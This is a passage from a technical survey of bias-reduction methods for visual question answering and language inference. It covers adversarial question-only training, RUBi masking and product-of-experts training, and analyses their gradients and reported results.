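| What kind of | Other | 3,141 | 51.43 | 35.51 |
| Is the | Other | 1,148 | 50.44 | 4.40 |

The adversary improved accuracy most where the training answers were most lopsided. In the v1 training set, "no" is the right answer to about 90% of the questions that begin "Is there a", and plain Pythia got only 17% of such questions right on the test set. But with the adversary, accuracy fell by 12 points on Yes/No questions that begin "Is this", where plain Pythia had done well.

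Accuracy on "What color is the" questions fell by more than half. Questions like this usually have between 3 and 20 common answers, and a model that can't detect that the answer should be a color has many more wrong answers to choose from. Accuracy fell most on a group of questions that begin with "Is the" but mostly aren't answered with yes or no. Many of these presumably offer a choice, such as whether a dog is black or white, which the model can't recognize from the opening words alone.

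The researchers also picked wrong answers to Other questions at random and sorted them by hand into four groups:

- **The wrong kind of answer.** Asked "What animal is pictured?", the model answered "beach" for one photograph and "wedding" for another. Both may describe the scene well, but neither is an animal. The banana example above predicts this error.
- **Lost world knowledge.** The model had trouble with questions where ordinary expectations help, such as the color of mustard or of a sunset.
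- **Distraction by a salient object.** A parrot's bright orange color drew the model away from the part of the image that the question was about.
- **Reliance on generic image features.** When the answer depended on a small region, such as the picture on a television screen, the model answered from whatever dominated the photograph. In one case that was a cat. Plain Pythia got these questions wrong too, but by falling back on common answers such as "tennis".

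The paper doesn't count the errors in each group, so it is unclear which kind was most common. In all four groups, the model relied too little on the question or on reasonable expectations about the answer. Grand and Belinkov suggest applying more adversarial pressure to the first few words, which carry most of the skew, and less to the rest. That might help with the parrot example, but it would be riskier for questions that begin "What color is the", because those words also indicate what kind of answer is needed.

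### Why the two papers disagree about in-domain accuracy

Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that the adversary alone lowered UpDn's accuracy on VQA v2 by 2.95 points, from 63.48%. Pythia started at almost the same accuracy, 63.27%, but lost 14.49 points. The coefficients don't obviously explain the difference. Ramakrishnan and colleagues multiplied the reversed gradient by 0.005, and Grand and Belinkov's two coefficients on v2 also multiply to 0.005, though the two programs may scale their losses differently.

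Grand and Belinkov suggest that their larger in-domain losses were a trade-off for larger test gains. Across their runs on VQA-CP v1, higher test scores tended to go with lower in-domain scores ($p = 0.013$). On v2 they found no significant relationship ($p = 0.141$), and the explanation fits those results poorly. Without a schedule, Pythia with the adversary scored 36.33% on the test set, below the 40.08% that Ramakrishnan and colleagues got from UpDn with an adversary, yet its score on VQA v2 fell almost five times as much.

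The difference-of-entropies term can't explain the gap either, because the loss of 2.95 points comes from a run without it. The two teams also stopped training by different rules. Ramakrishnan and colleagues told Grand and Belinkov that they had trained for a fixed period, based on how long the model took to peak on VQA v2. Grand and Belinkov point to unknown differences in implementation, which they couldn't check because the earlier code was not public. Neither paper establishes how much in-domain accuracy a model must lose when trained with the adversary.

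### Whether the information is gone

An adversary may fail only because it hasn't kept up with changes in the encoder. Neither VQA paper reports training a new classifier on the frozen encoding to check this. The closest evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither.

In natural language inference, models can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, much as a VQA model can guess the answer from the question. In SNLI, a large dataset for this task, a hypothesis that contains "nobody" or "sleeping" usually contradicts its premise. A hypothesis-only model scores about 69%, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) used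 reversed gradients to train an encoder against a hypothesis-only adversary. The adversary did poorly, as intended. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, the classifier scored close to an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so most of the information was still in the encoder's representation.

The main model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.22% to 83.56%. One reason may be that the adversary removed so little. Another may be that every SNLI example has the same three possible labels, so the hypothesis contains no information about the kind of answer for an adversary to destroy. The team's other method, which paired some hypotheses with a random premise and penalized the model for predicting the original label, removed more. At its strongest settings, a new classifier scored below the 63.26% it reached using an encoder with random, untrained weights.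 But even the version that did best on validation data scored only 78.30% on the main task.

Adding adversaries helps up to a point. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, varied the number of adversaries and the length of the sentence vector. The table gives the best score that any of 20 new classifiers reached on the frozen encoding.

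| Vector length | No adversary | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 57 | 53 |

Longer vectors can apparently encode the information in more ways that a single adversary misses. Putting a very large weight on one adversary also removed more of the information, but it sharply reduced the main model's accuracy, which using 20 adversaries did not. Models trained against 20 adversaries gained 1.6 points on a harder subset of SNLI that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, so partial removal seems to help. However, all the classifiers in the table are linear. When Stacey and colleagues trained a nonlinear classifier on a 2,048-number encoding learned against ten linear adversaries, it recovered 66%. Making the adversaries nonlinear too only reduced this to 62%.

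Some of the earlier evidence faces a serious objection. Elazar and Goldberg had recovered authors' race, age and gender from tweets after adversarial training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, tested the age and gender classifiers on text from other collections. Accuracy mostly fell to about 50%, though it was 55% for age on blogs. They conclude that the classifiers had found accidental patterns in one sample of tweets, which would not bias decisions about new people. They did not repeat the experiment on race.

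The objection is weaker for VQA because the question-only adversary is supposed to remove patterns that hold in one dataset and fail elsewhere. If a new classifier trained on the encoding could learn that "Is there a" questions usually have the answer "no" in the training set, the main model could still use that shortcut.

However, a model does not necessarily use all the information that can be recovered from its representation, and Kumar and colleagues criticize recovery tests for this reason. They propose measuring accuracy on examples where the usual correlation fails, and comparing it with the accuracy of a model that could not have learned the correlation. By this measure, adversarial training reduced a language inference model's reliance on negation words, but much of that reliance remained, and it made no significant difference on two sets of tweets. When they started from a classifier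 that did not use the unwanted feature, adversarial training caused the classifier to start using it.

Other work also finds that what an encoding contains is a poor guide to how the model uses it. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied methods that change the loss rather than act on the encoding directly. These methods use the predictions of a bias-only model, which sees only the features that the main model should not rely on. In one case, accuracy on examples where word overlap between the sentences is misleading rose from 38.9% to 75.3%, yet a simple classifier's accuracy at detecting the overlap from the encoding also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%. Conversely, *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that a cue can still affect decisions after a linear classifier has almost lost the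 ability to detect it, for example because the network encodes the cue nonlinearly.

Methods for erasing information have improved since 2019. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes adversarial erasure as often incomplete and sometimes unstable, and replaces the adversary with a direct penalty on statistical dependence. The method also trains the encoder so that a second network can rebuild the original encoding from the erased one and the erased concept's label, which discourages the encoder from discarding anything else. On short biographies, it cut the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still predict the person's profession 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the best earlier method at the same level of erasure.

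Their guarantees assume that the concept to erase is independent of everything worth keeping. Simai and colleagues note that when the two are entangled, no method can completely erase one and fully preserve the other. Gender and profession, for example, are correlated, but people can still label them separately. The question-only adversary has no separate label for the shortcut because it is trained to predict the answer itself.

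## RUBi: masking the main model's scores with a question-only branch

In RUBi, short for "reducing unimodal biases", Cadene and colleagues train a model to guess answers from the question alone and use its output to rescale the main model's scores during training. Examples whose answers can be guessed this way should then contribute little to what the main model learns. RUBi does not try to erase anything from the question encoding, and it works with any network that outputs one logit per candidate answer.

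### The branch, the mask and the two losses

The question-only model is a branch attached to the main model's question encoder $e_q$. A three-layer network, $nn_q$, takes the question vector and outputs one number for each of the 3,000 candidate answers. RUBi uses these numbers in two ways.

A sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, which gives the mask. During training, RUBi multiplies each of the main model's logits by the mask value for the same answer:

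$$f_{QM}(v,q) = f(v,q) \odot \sigma\big(nn_q(e_q(q))\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The same numbers also pass through one more linear layer, $c_q$, which produces the branch's own predictions:

$$f_Q(q) = c_q\big(nn_q(e_q(q))\big).$$

Each set of predictions has a cross-entropy loss. $L_{QM}$ scores the masked predictions, $L_{QO}$ scores the question-only predictions, and training minimizes their sum. The two losses update different parts of the network, as Cadene and colleagues specify:

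| Loss | Fusion step and classifier | Question encoder | $nn_q$ | $c_q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{QM}$ | Updated to lower it | Updated to lower it | Updated to lower it | No update |
| $L_{QO}$ | No update | No update | Updated to lower it | Updated to lower it |

RUBi stops the gradient of the question-only loss before it reaches the encoder, because this gradient would otherwise train the encoder to make answers easier to guess from the question. In the code released by Cadene and Dancette (2019), a function multiplies the gradient by zero where the branch meets the encoder. A gradient reversal layer in the same place would multiply it by $-\lambda$. The zero also blocks the part of $L_{QM}$'s gradient that flows back through the mask, so the encoder learns only through the main model. Both networks are trained to lower their losses, and neither has to adapt to a network trained against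 it, as the adversary did.

NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019 and published its reviews, in which one reviewer questioned the extra classifier layer $c_q$ because the outputs of $nn_q$ could already serve as logits. One reason to add the layer is that a softmax and a sigmoid respond differently to the same numbers. Adding 10 to every output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but pushes nearly every mask value to 1. With $c_q$ in between, $nn_q$ can output values that make a useful mask, and $c_q$ can convert them into good predictions.

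After training, Cadene and colleagues discard the branch, and the main model answers using its own unmasked logits. RUBi later motivated a causal method, Counterfactual VQA, according to *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (2023).

### How the mask changes the loss

Cadene and colleagues illustrate the mask with the question "What color is the banana?" Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the branch gives "yellow" a mask value of 0.8 and the other colors lower values. When the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.8 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. When the banana is green, the mask favors the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

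The RUBi paper concludes that the gradients passed back through the main model shrink for the most biased examples and grow for the less biased ones. This claim needs checking, because a loss can rise without its gradient rising.

Write $z_k$ for the main model's logit for answer $k$, $\sigma_k$ for its mask value and $p_k$ for its probability after masking. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the masked score $\sigma_k z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, as in ordinary training. By the chain rule, the gradient on the logit itself is

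$$\frac{\partial L_{QM}}{\partial z_k} = \sigma_k\,(p_k - y_k).$$

The mask therefore affects the gradient both by changing the probability $p_k$ and by multiplying the result by $\sigma_k$, which is always below 1.

Suppose the main model gives yellow and green a logit of 2 each, and the mask values are 0.8 and 0.2. The masked scores are 1.6 and 0.4, so the probabilities become 0.77 and 0.23. The table gives the loss and the size of the gradient for each logit.

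| Example | Loss | Upward push on the right answer | Downward push on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either banana, no mask | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yellow banana, masked | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Green banana, masked | 1.46 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

With the mask, the loss on the green banana more than doubles, but the upward push on "green" shrinks from 0.50 to 0.15. Only the downward push on "yellow" grows, from 0.50 to 0.61. The two pushes add up to 0.77, compared with 1.00 without the mask, so the total gradient in this example is smaller even though the loss is larger.

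With logits of 4 and mask values of 0.95 and 0.50, the pushes for a green banana instead add up to 1.24. But the upward push on the right answer can't exceed that answer's mask value. If the branch gives "green" a mask value of 0.2, the upward push on the "green" logit for a green banana is at most 0.2, however wrong the model is.

The claim is more accurate when it refers to relative weight. Without the mask, a yellow banana and a green banana push equally hard, but with it the green banana pushes more than three times as hard (0.77 against 0.23). In a training set of 90 yellow bananas and 10 green ones, the mask reduces the net upward push on the "yellow" logit from 40 to about 10.5. The net push would be zero if the masked probability of "yellow" were exactly 90%, because the mask would then account for the whole skew. The main model could then keep the two colors' scores equal until it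 learned to tell them apart from the image. The product-of-experts methods in the next section serve the same goal by combining probabilities.

The formula also suggests that training examples with green bananas push the main model mostly to lower its score for "yellow", and only weakly to raise its score for "green". This hardly matters for a yes/no question, since lowering "no" leaves "yes" as the only sensible answer, but lowering "yellow" on a color question still leaves many other colors to choose from.

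### Zero and negative logits

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (2, 2), (0, 0) and (−2, −2) all give yellow and green 50% each. Multiplying by a mask removes this property, because it pulls each score toward zero. The same mask of (0.8, 0.2) has three different effects:

| Logits for yellow and green | Masked scores | Masked probability of yellow |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1.6, 0.4 | 77% |
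| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50% |
| −2, −2 | −1.6, −0.4 | 23% |

When a logit $z_k$ is zero, the mask cannot change it, and $L_{QM}$ provides no gradient to the mask value, because that gradient is $z_k(p_k - y_k)$. When the logits are negative, a smaller mask value makes an answer more likely, so the mask that favored "yellow" now favors "green". A high mask value therefore supports an answer only when the logits are positive, and the formula does not guarantee that they are.

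A mask value near zero only moves an answer's score close to zero, which doesn't rule the answer out. If the right answer has a masked score of 8 and the other 2,999 candidates have scores of zero, the right answer's probability is still only about 50%. To raise it further, the network needs clearly negative scores for most wrong answers, and the mask can't produce those from positive logits. Training therefore still pushes the main model to learn that "tennis" doesn't answer a question about color.

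### Results on VQA-CP and VQA v2

Cadene and colleagues tested RUBi mainly on a simple network of their own, which combines the question vector with each of 36 detected image regions, takes the largest value of each feature across regions, and classifies the result. They also applied RUBi to SAN and UpDn, using Ramakrishnan and colleagues' optimization procedure. The table gives VQA-CP v2 test scores, including those of two resampling baselines explained below. Scores for the baseline network and its RUBi version are averages over five random seeds.

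| Model | Overall | Yes/No | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 |
| + balanced sampling | 40.38 | 57.99 | 10.07 | 39.23 |
| + balanced sampling by question type | 42.11 | 61.55 | 11.26 | 40.39 |
| + RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |
| SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
| SAN + RUBi | 37.63 | 59.49 | 13.71 | 32.74 |
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
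| UpDn + RUBi | 44.23 | 67.05 | 17.48 | 39.61 |

RUBi raised the baseline network's score by 8.65 points. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.51 with RUBi and 0.07 without it, so variation between runs can't explain the gain. RUBi also scored higher than the adversary combined with the entropy term, by 4.34 points on SAN and 3.06 on UpDn.

Yes/No questions account for most of the improvement. Weighted by their share of the test set, they contribute about 7.5 points of the baseline network's 8.65-point gain, and its accuracy on Other questions didn't change. SAN is the exception, because about half of its 12.67-point gain came from Other questions. UpDn's accuracy on Other questions fell by 6.44 points, from 46.05% to 39.61%, which cancelled about half of its gain on Yes/No questions. With the adversarial method, UpDn's accuracy on Other questions fell by almost 11 points.

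The weak upward push on rare answers may explain part of UpDn's loss, but it would also apply to SAN, which improved. Cadene and colleagues suggest that UpDn gained less than SAN because it relied less on the language prior. That doesn't explain why their own network, which began with almost the same Yes/No accuracy as UpDn, gained nearly twice as much overall. A NeurIPS reviewer also asked about this difference.

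RUBi also raised overall accuracy on VQA-CP v1, from 37.13% to 46.93% for the baseline network, from 26.88% to 46.08% for SAN and from 37.15% to 44.81% for UpDn. UpDn's accuracy on Other questions again fell, from 43.00% to 32.13%, while the other two networks gained a little.

VQA-CP has no validation set, which is a problem for RUBi as well. Cadene and colleagues trained until convergence instead of stopping at a chosen point. However, the code from Cadene and Dancette evaluates each epoch on the test questions, and its comparison script displays the best score from each run. Anyone who used that script to choose settings would be tuning on the test set. A NeurIPS reviewer raised the broader concern that success on VQA-CP is less significant because RUBi and its predecessors were designed by people who knew how the dataset had been built.

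On the VQA v2 validation set, where the training frequencies still hold, RUBi lowered the baseline network's accuracy from 63.10% to 61.16%. This 1.94-point loss is larger than the 0.73 points UpDn lost with the adversary and entropy term, though the networks differ.

In a later replication, *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) retrained UpDn with RUBi and found a much larger loss on VQA v2. Accuracy fell from 63.79% to 58.19% according to the main results, or to 55.19% according to the appendix. The scores by answer type fit the lower figure better. On VQA-CP v2, overall accuracy rose from 39.89% to 45.42%. Accuracy on Other questions fell by only 1.5 points, so the larger drop in the original experiment isn't inevitable.

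Most of that in-domain loss came from Yes/No questions, where accuracy fell from 80.94% to about 63%. UpDn with RUBi did worse on these questions than the question-only model of 2017, which scored 67.95% on the same type of question in VQA v2. It had apparently lost much of the language prior without making full use of the image.

### Balanced sampling as a simpler alternative

If skewed answers cause the problem, one remedy is to change how often each example appears in training. Cadene and colleagues tried two versions of this. Balanced sampling draws questions so that every answer is equally common overall. Balanced sampling by question type makes answers equally common within each question type, so "white" and "blue" would be equally frequent answers to "What color is the" questions, and keeps the original mix of question types.

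Sampling by question type raised the baseline network from 38.46% to 42.11%, a gain about two fifths as large as RUBi's. The result is slightly above the 41.17% that UpDn reached with the adversary and the entropy term, although UpDn started from a higher score. One NeurIPS reviewer observed that the field had neglected such simple baselines, and that good results on VQA-CP were hard to judge without them.

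Resampling by question type can't remove the skew in more specific questions. It makes yellow no more common than other colors across all color questions, but "yellow" can still be the answer to most questions about bananas. RUBi's branch receives the whole question, so its mask can depend on the word "banana". Both sampling schemes also lowered accuracy on Number and Other questions, perhaps because the network sees the few examples of rare answers many times.

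### Removing or replacing parts of the method

The form of the mask matters a great deal. Replacing the sigmoid with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, lowered the best model's score on VQA-CP v2 by 7.09 points, to only about 1.6 points above the baseline network. A ReLU has no upper limit, so the branch can enlarge the logits as well as shrink them. Adding the branch's output to the logits instead of multiplying scored even lower. Addition removes the factor $\sigma_k$ from the gradient, so the updates that raise the scores of rare answers are no longer scaled down, but this didn't help on VQA-CP v2.

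The question-only loss made less difference on two of the three networks. Without this loss, $c_q$ is unused and $nn_q$ learns only from the loss on the masked predictions.

| Model with RUBi | With $L_{QO}$ | Without $L_{QO}$ | Without RUBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 47.11 | 46.11 | 38.46 |
| SAN | 37.63 | 36.96 | 24.96 |
| UpDn | 44.23 | 39.47 | 39.74 |

On the baseline network and SAN, the mask learned almost everything useful from $L_{QM}$. This makes sense when the logits are positive, because lowering $L_{QM}$ then raises the mask for answers that are often right and lowers it for answers that are often wrong. On UpDn, removing the question-only loss left the score slightly below that of the plain model. The loss also affects which types of question improve. Without it, the baseline network's score rose from 20.28% to 26.85% on Number questions but fell from 43.18% to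 39.31% on Other questions.

Han and colleagues tested whether the branch has to be restricted to the question. When they gave it the main model's combined representation of image and question, UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 fell to 37.53%, below the plain model's 39.89%. A branch with access to the image can also predict answers that require the image, so its mask reduces the weight of examples the main model should learn from.

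In another control, Han and colleagues left the question-only branch unchanged but fed the main model's classifier only the image features. RUBi then lowered accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 33.18% to 23.53%. They reason that such a classifier has no link between question and answer for RUBi to break. Another explanation is that the mask supplied information about the question during training, which the classifier lacked once the branch was removed.

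### Comparison with human attention

Higher accuracy on VQA-CP could mean that a model has better visual grounding, so that it bases its answers on the relevant part of the image. Cadene and colleagues tested this with VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). Workers saw a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and sharpened just enough of the photograph for someone else to answer the question from it.

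Das and colleagues compare a model's attention with a person's by shrinking both maps to a 14 × 14 grid, ranking the 196 cells by attention and correlating the rankings. Random maps score 0, and maps from different people score 0.623 against each other. The table shows how RUBi changed the scores.

| Model | Without RUBi | With RUBi | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 0.431 | 0.443 | +0.012 |
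| SAN | 0.191 | 0.210 | +0.019 |
| UpDn | 0.449 | 0.446 | −0.003 |

These changes are tiny, and one is negative. Cadene and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, but differences in implementation clearly affect them more than RUBi does. Das and colleagues had measured 0.249 for their version of SAN, which differs by 0.058 from the plain SAN in the table.

Even the highest score in the table is below the 0.458 correlation with human attention that Das and colleagues found for a fixed map centered on the middle of the image. That map ignores both the question and the image's contents, but it correlates with human attention because people tend to ask about objects near the center. A model that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer scores 0.497. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that didn't favor the center, this model's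 score fell to −0.063 and SAN's to 0.038. A small gain on the full set could therefore come from slightly more attention to the middle of the image.

The comparison also doesn't cover VQA-CP, where RUBi helped most. Cadene and colleagues trained the compared models on VQA v1 and tested them on part of its validation set, where the answer frequencies match those in training. The models that gained accuracy on VQA-CP were separate copies. The results therefore provide little evidence that RUBi improved grounding, but they don't rule out an improvement on VQA-CP.

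One of the paper's examples shows that an answer can change while the model still attends mostly to the same part of the image. For "Is this person skiing?", most training answers are "yes" and most test answers are "no". The baseline network almost always answered "yes", whereas RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time. In the photograph Cadene and colleagues show, both models gave the most weight to the person's shoes. They suggest that RUBi's model responded to the absence of skis there, but a weaker preference for "yes" would produce the same answer.

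Agreement with human attention is a poor guide to a model's ability. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports correlations of about −0.20 on VQA-HAT for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OV, which are much more capable than UpDn. The study uses a different method to identify the image regions that affect a model's answer, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for RUBi.

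Han and colleagues measured grounding on VQA-CP v2. They counted an answer as grounded if the region that people had marked as relevant was among the model's four most attended regions. With RUBi, the grounded share fell from 44.27% to 39.60% among UpDn's correct answers and from 40.63% to 33.33% among its wrong answers. Han and colleagues treat the gap between the two shares as a sign that a model uses what it attends to, and RUBi widened this gap from about 4 points to about 6. By this measure, UpDn with RUBi attended to the relevant region less often, but its attention to that region was more closely associated with a correct answer.

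## Product-of-experts training and the learned mixin

The effect of RUBi's mask depends on the sign of the main model's logits, a problem that working with probabilities avoids. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the main model in a product of experts, which multiplies two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. The other model is frozen and already predicts the common answers, so learning them too would do little to reduce the training loss.

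### Training in two stages

The first stage trains the bias-only model. For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues give this model only the question type, which is one of 65 labels for a question's opening words. For "What color is the banana?", the model learns how often each answer follows "What color is" but doesn't receive the word "banana". It therefore captures a narrower prior than RUBi's question-only branch, which receives the whole question.

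In the second stage, the bias-only model stays fixed. For each training example, let $b_k$ be its probability for answer $k$ and $p_k$ the main model's. The combined prediction is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j},$$

which is the same as adding the logarithms of the two probabilities and applying a softmax. The cross-entropy loss scores $\hat p$, and its gradient updates only the main model. After training, the main model answers alone.

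Clark and colleagues call this version the bias product. He, Zha and Wang proposed the same product at about the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019). *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) kept the two stages but used a weak model not designed around a particular shortcut.

The main model for VQA is UpDn, which scores each candidate answer separately. Clark and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each answer as a two-way choice between right and wrong. They also add a small learned amount to the bias-only probabilities, because some of these would otherwise be exactly zero.

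### Deriving the product from Bayes' rule

Split each example into its question type $x_b$ and everything else, $x_r$, which covers the image and the rest of the question. Ideally the main model would compute $p(a \mid x_r)$, the probability of answer $a$ without the question type. Training it on $x_r$ directly is usually impossible, because nobody can cleanly cut the bias out of an example. The training data do show how the answer depends on both parts together, and Bayes' rule breaks that relationship into factors:

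$$
\begin{aligned}
p(a \mid x_b, x_r) &\propto p(a \mid x_r)\; p(x_b \mid a, x_r) \\
&= p(a \mid x_r)\; p(x_b \mid a) \\
&\propto p(a \mid x_r)\; \frac{p(a \mid x_b)}{p(a)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line applies Bayes' rule with $x_r$ held fixed. The second assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the answer is known, the rest of the example provides no further information about the question type. The third applies Bayes' rule again. The bias-only model estimates $p(a \mid x_b)$, so the main model has to supply the remaining factor for the product to match the training data. Clark and colleagues leave out the division by $p(a)$. For VQA, they do this because they also want to remove the general preference for common answers.

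Conditional independence is a strong assumption for VQA. For example, questions that begin "How many people are" and have the answer "2" mostly come with photographs of people, so the image carries information about the question type even when the answer is known.

### Why the main model stops learning the prior

In the earlier example of 100 bananas, 90 are yellow and 10 are green. Suppose a bias-only model gives yellow 0.9 and green 0.1. If the main model starts at 50% for each color, the combined prediction is 90% yellow. The gradient on the main model's logit for answer $k$ is $\hat p_k - y_k$, without the extra factor that RUBi's mask introduces. Each yellow banana pushes the "yellow" logit up by 0.1, and each green banana pushes it down by 0.9. The pushes total 9 in each direction, so the average gradient is zero, whereas ordinary training would give a net push of 40 toward "yellow".

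Gradients that depend on the image don't cancel in this way. If the main model learns to assign 90% probability to the correct color for every banana, the average loss of the combined prediction falls from 0.33 to 0.08. A green banana also pushes the "green" logit up with the full gradient of 0.9, which RUBi's mask would have limited.

The product has a drawback that RUBi's mask largely avoids. If the bias-only model gives "tennis" a probability near zero on color questions, the combined probability is near zero whatever the main model outputs, so training hardly pushes the main model to lower its own score for "tennis". Once the bias-only model is discarded after training, nothing else rules that answer out. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) object to discarding the question-only model for this reason.

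### What happens when the bias-only model is overconfident

The cancellation depends on the bias-only probabilities being accurate. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, give the main model's best possible output as

$$p^*_k \propto \frac{P(a = k \mid x)}{b_k},$$

where $P(a = k \mid x)$ is the true probability of the answer given the whole input. For a main model that can't yet tell the bananas apart, that probability is 90% for yellow. The table shows the result for four bias-only models.

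| Bias-only probability of yellow | Main model's probability of yellow |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 8% |

An underconfident bias-only model leaves part of the prior for the main model to learn. If the bias-only model is overconfident, the main model learns a reversed prior to compensate. When the frozen model's confidence is 99%, for example, the main model learns odds of about eleven to one in favor of green.

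A clear photograph would override this preference, but an ambiguous one might not. If a blurred photograph favors yellow by 3 to 1, combining it with the 9-to-1 prior makes yellow 96% likely. Dividing by accurate bias-only probabilities (0.9 and 0.1) leaves the main model at 75% yellow, which matches the photograph. Dividing by 0.99 and 0.01 leaves it at 21%, so it answers "green" even though both the photograph and the prior favor yellow.

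Xiong and colleagues prove two general results for the case of two answers. Once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a threshold, further error makes the debiased model agree less often with the answer that the legitimate evidence supports. The threshold is lower when that evidence is less conclusive. They also show that debiasing changes the best in-domain answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the full input justifies. In the blurred photograph example, the answer changes because the bias-only probability of 99% exceeds the 96% that the full input justifies, whereas a bias-only probability of 90% would not have changed it.

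A model is calibrated if about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% probability are right. Xiong and colleagues found that bias-only models for two language tasks were not calibrated, and tried two corrections before training the main model. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which changes the model's confidence but not its top answer. Dividing by about 2.1 would lower the probability of "yellow" from 99% to 90%. The Dirichlet method fits a linear transformation of the log probabilities and can also change the top answer.

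One task was FEVER, in which a model checks a claim against evidence. The bias-only model received only the claim. The out-of-distribution test removes the link between a claim's wording and its label.

| Training on FEVER | In-domain | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 84.0 | 62.0 |
| + temperature scaling | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| + Dirichlet calibration | 87.1 | 65.9 |

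The Dirichlet method produced the larger gain, but it also raised the bias-only model's accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7%, so the gain may not come from calibration alone. Temperature scaling better isolates the effect of confidence, but its gain of 1.3 points is about equal to the standard deviation between runs. On HANS, a language inference test where word overlap is misleading, temperature scaling raised the product's accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1%, well within the variation between runs. Results on image classification were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image labels are less open to dispute than judgments about language, which would make calibration matter less. They did not test VQA.

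### Reweighting examples

A simpler way to use the bias-only model is to multiply each example's ordinary loss by $1 - b_a$, where $b_a$ is the bias-only probability of the right answer. Yellow bananas then have a weight of 0.1 and green bananas 0.9, so the 90 yellow bananas have the same total weight as the 10 green ones, which removes the prior.

This balance is exact only with two answers. If three answers have frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%, their total weights are in the ratio 21 to 16 to 9, so some of the prior remains. Xiong and colleagues also tested a version that divides the loss by $b_a$. This version balances any number of answers, but an answer with a bias-only probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000.

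*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) generalizes the simple weight to $(1 - b_a)^\gamma$ and uses $\gamma = 2$. Squaring gives each yellow banana a weight of 0.01 and each green one 0.81, so the green ones outweigh the yellow ones nine to one in total. With an accurate bias-only model and only two answers, this setting reverses the prior.

Product-of-experts training changes the gradient for each answer separately, whereas reweighting scales an example's whole gradient by a single number. The two are easy to confuse because a product of experts also shrinks the gradient on easily guessed examples. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, describes the method as down-weighting examples according to the bias model's confidence.

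### A learned weight for the bias-only model

The product uses the bias-only model at full strength on every example, even when the rest of the input shows that the usual answer must be wrong. "Is this a photo or painting?" begins like a yes/no question, but neither "yes" nor "no" answers it. Clark and colleagues therefore introduced the learned mixin, which adds a weight $g(x)$ for each example:

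$$\hat p_k \propto p_k\, b_k^{\,g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{u \cdot h(x)}\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer, and $u$ is a vector learned with the rest of the main model. The logarithm keeps $g$ positive, so the weighting can't reverse the bias-only model's ranking of the answers. A weight of $g = 1$ gives the ordinary product, and $g = 0$ removes the bias-only model from the prediction.

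The extra freedom lets the main model learn the prior after all. Suppose the bias-only model is accurate and the main model can't yet use the image. The combined prediction is best when it equals $b$, which requires $p_k \propto b_k^{1-g}$. For the bananas, three quite different main models meet this condition:

| Weight $g$ | Main model's probability of yellow | Combined probability of yellow |
|---|---|---|
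| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |

All three have the same training loss, so cross-entropy does not keep $g$ away from zero. When $g$ reaches zero, training is the same as training without debiasing. Clark and colleagues observed this collapse on a reading-comprehension task, where $g$ averaged only 0.13.

To prevent it, they add a penalty to the loss,

$$R = \beta\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big),$$

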